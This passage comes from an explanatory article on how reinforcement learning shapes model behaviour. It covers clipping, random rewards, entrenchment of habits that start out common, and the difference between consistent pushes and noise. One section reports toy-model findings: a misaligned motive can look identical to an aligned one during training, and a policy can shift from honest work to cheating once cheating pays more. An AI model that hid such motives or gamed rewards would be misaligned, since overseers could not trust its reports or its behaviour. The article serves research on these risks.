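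There is therefore good evidence that clipping tends to make common behaviour more common, but poor evidence that random rewards teach a model mathematics. Without clipping, random rewards don't push the policy in any particular direction on average, to first order in the step size. Chen and colleagues derive a much smaller effect, proportional to the square of the step size. In a policy with two options, random updates on average flatten the distribution when one option has more than 82.4% of the probability and sharpen it when the split is more even.

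### Learning a skill with its original habits

A reward can raise a behaviour that it ignores if the model learns a rewarded skill in the form it already uses most. Geodesic, a research organisation, illustrates this with the toy model mentioned earlier, in which a model can complete a coding task while seeming happy or distressed. Both versions earn the same reward. With one logit for each version, the log of their ratio changes at the rate

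$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(R_{\max} - \bar R)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the reward for completing the task and $\bar R$ is the current average. The version that starts ahead pulls further ahead for as long as some responses still fail. The cause is the ordinary gradient's bias towards more common options.

Suppose the model starts with a 6% chance of completing the task happily, a 4% chance of completing it distressed and a 90% chance of failing. Solving the equations shows how the split between happy and distressed successes changes.

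| Success rate | Happy share of successes |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |

If nearly every response were happy from the start, training would make the rare distressed ones even rarer. Geodesic also ran simulations with sampled responses in which the two versions started out equally common, and which one took over depended on chance early in training.

Geodesic applies the same model to motives. An aligned and a misaligned way of thinking lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical training curves, but only the run that started with more aligned thinking led to good behaviour in the new situations. The motive behind successful responses can therefore change even when the responses all look the same.

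The entrenchment is permanent only if the rewards are equal. Geodesic also gave honest attempts an average reward of 0.8 and cheating a reward of 1. A policy that started out rarely cheating first learned to work honestly, but it switched to cheating after enough further training.

The proof that the initial leader grows steadily applies to exact gradients in this model, and Geodesic cautions that it does not prove the same for language models. The closest evidence from language models is only suggestive. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining, but a behaviour can also grow because it helps the model earn reward. A clean test would start copies of one model with a habit that has no effect on reward, vary the share of responses that show it, and measure those shares again after training.

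### Consistent direction or noise

Most of these routes push the policy in a consistent direction. Differences in strength move it towards the better-rewarded degree of a feature, and transfer moves it in the direction favoured on related prompts. A KL penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, an entropy bonus makes the options more equally likely, and clipping at the usual limits tends to favour what is already common. Length terms favour shorter or longer responses, depending on the sign of the leftover constant. Entrenchment favours whichever behaviour starts out more common, but if two start out equally common, the result depends on chance.

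Finite samples on their own mainly add noise, and so do random rewards without clipping. Repeating a run with different random seeds helps distinguish this noise from a consistent push, which moves most runs in the same direction.
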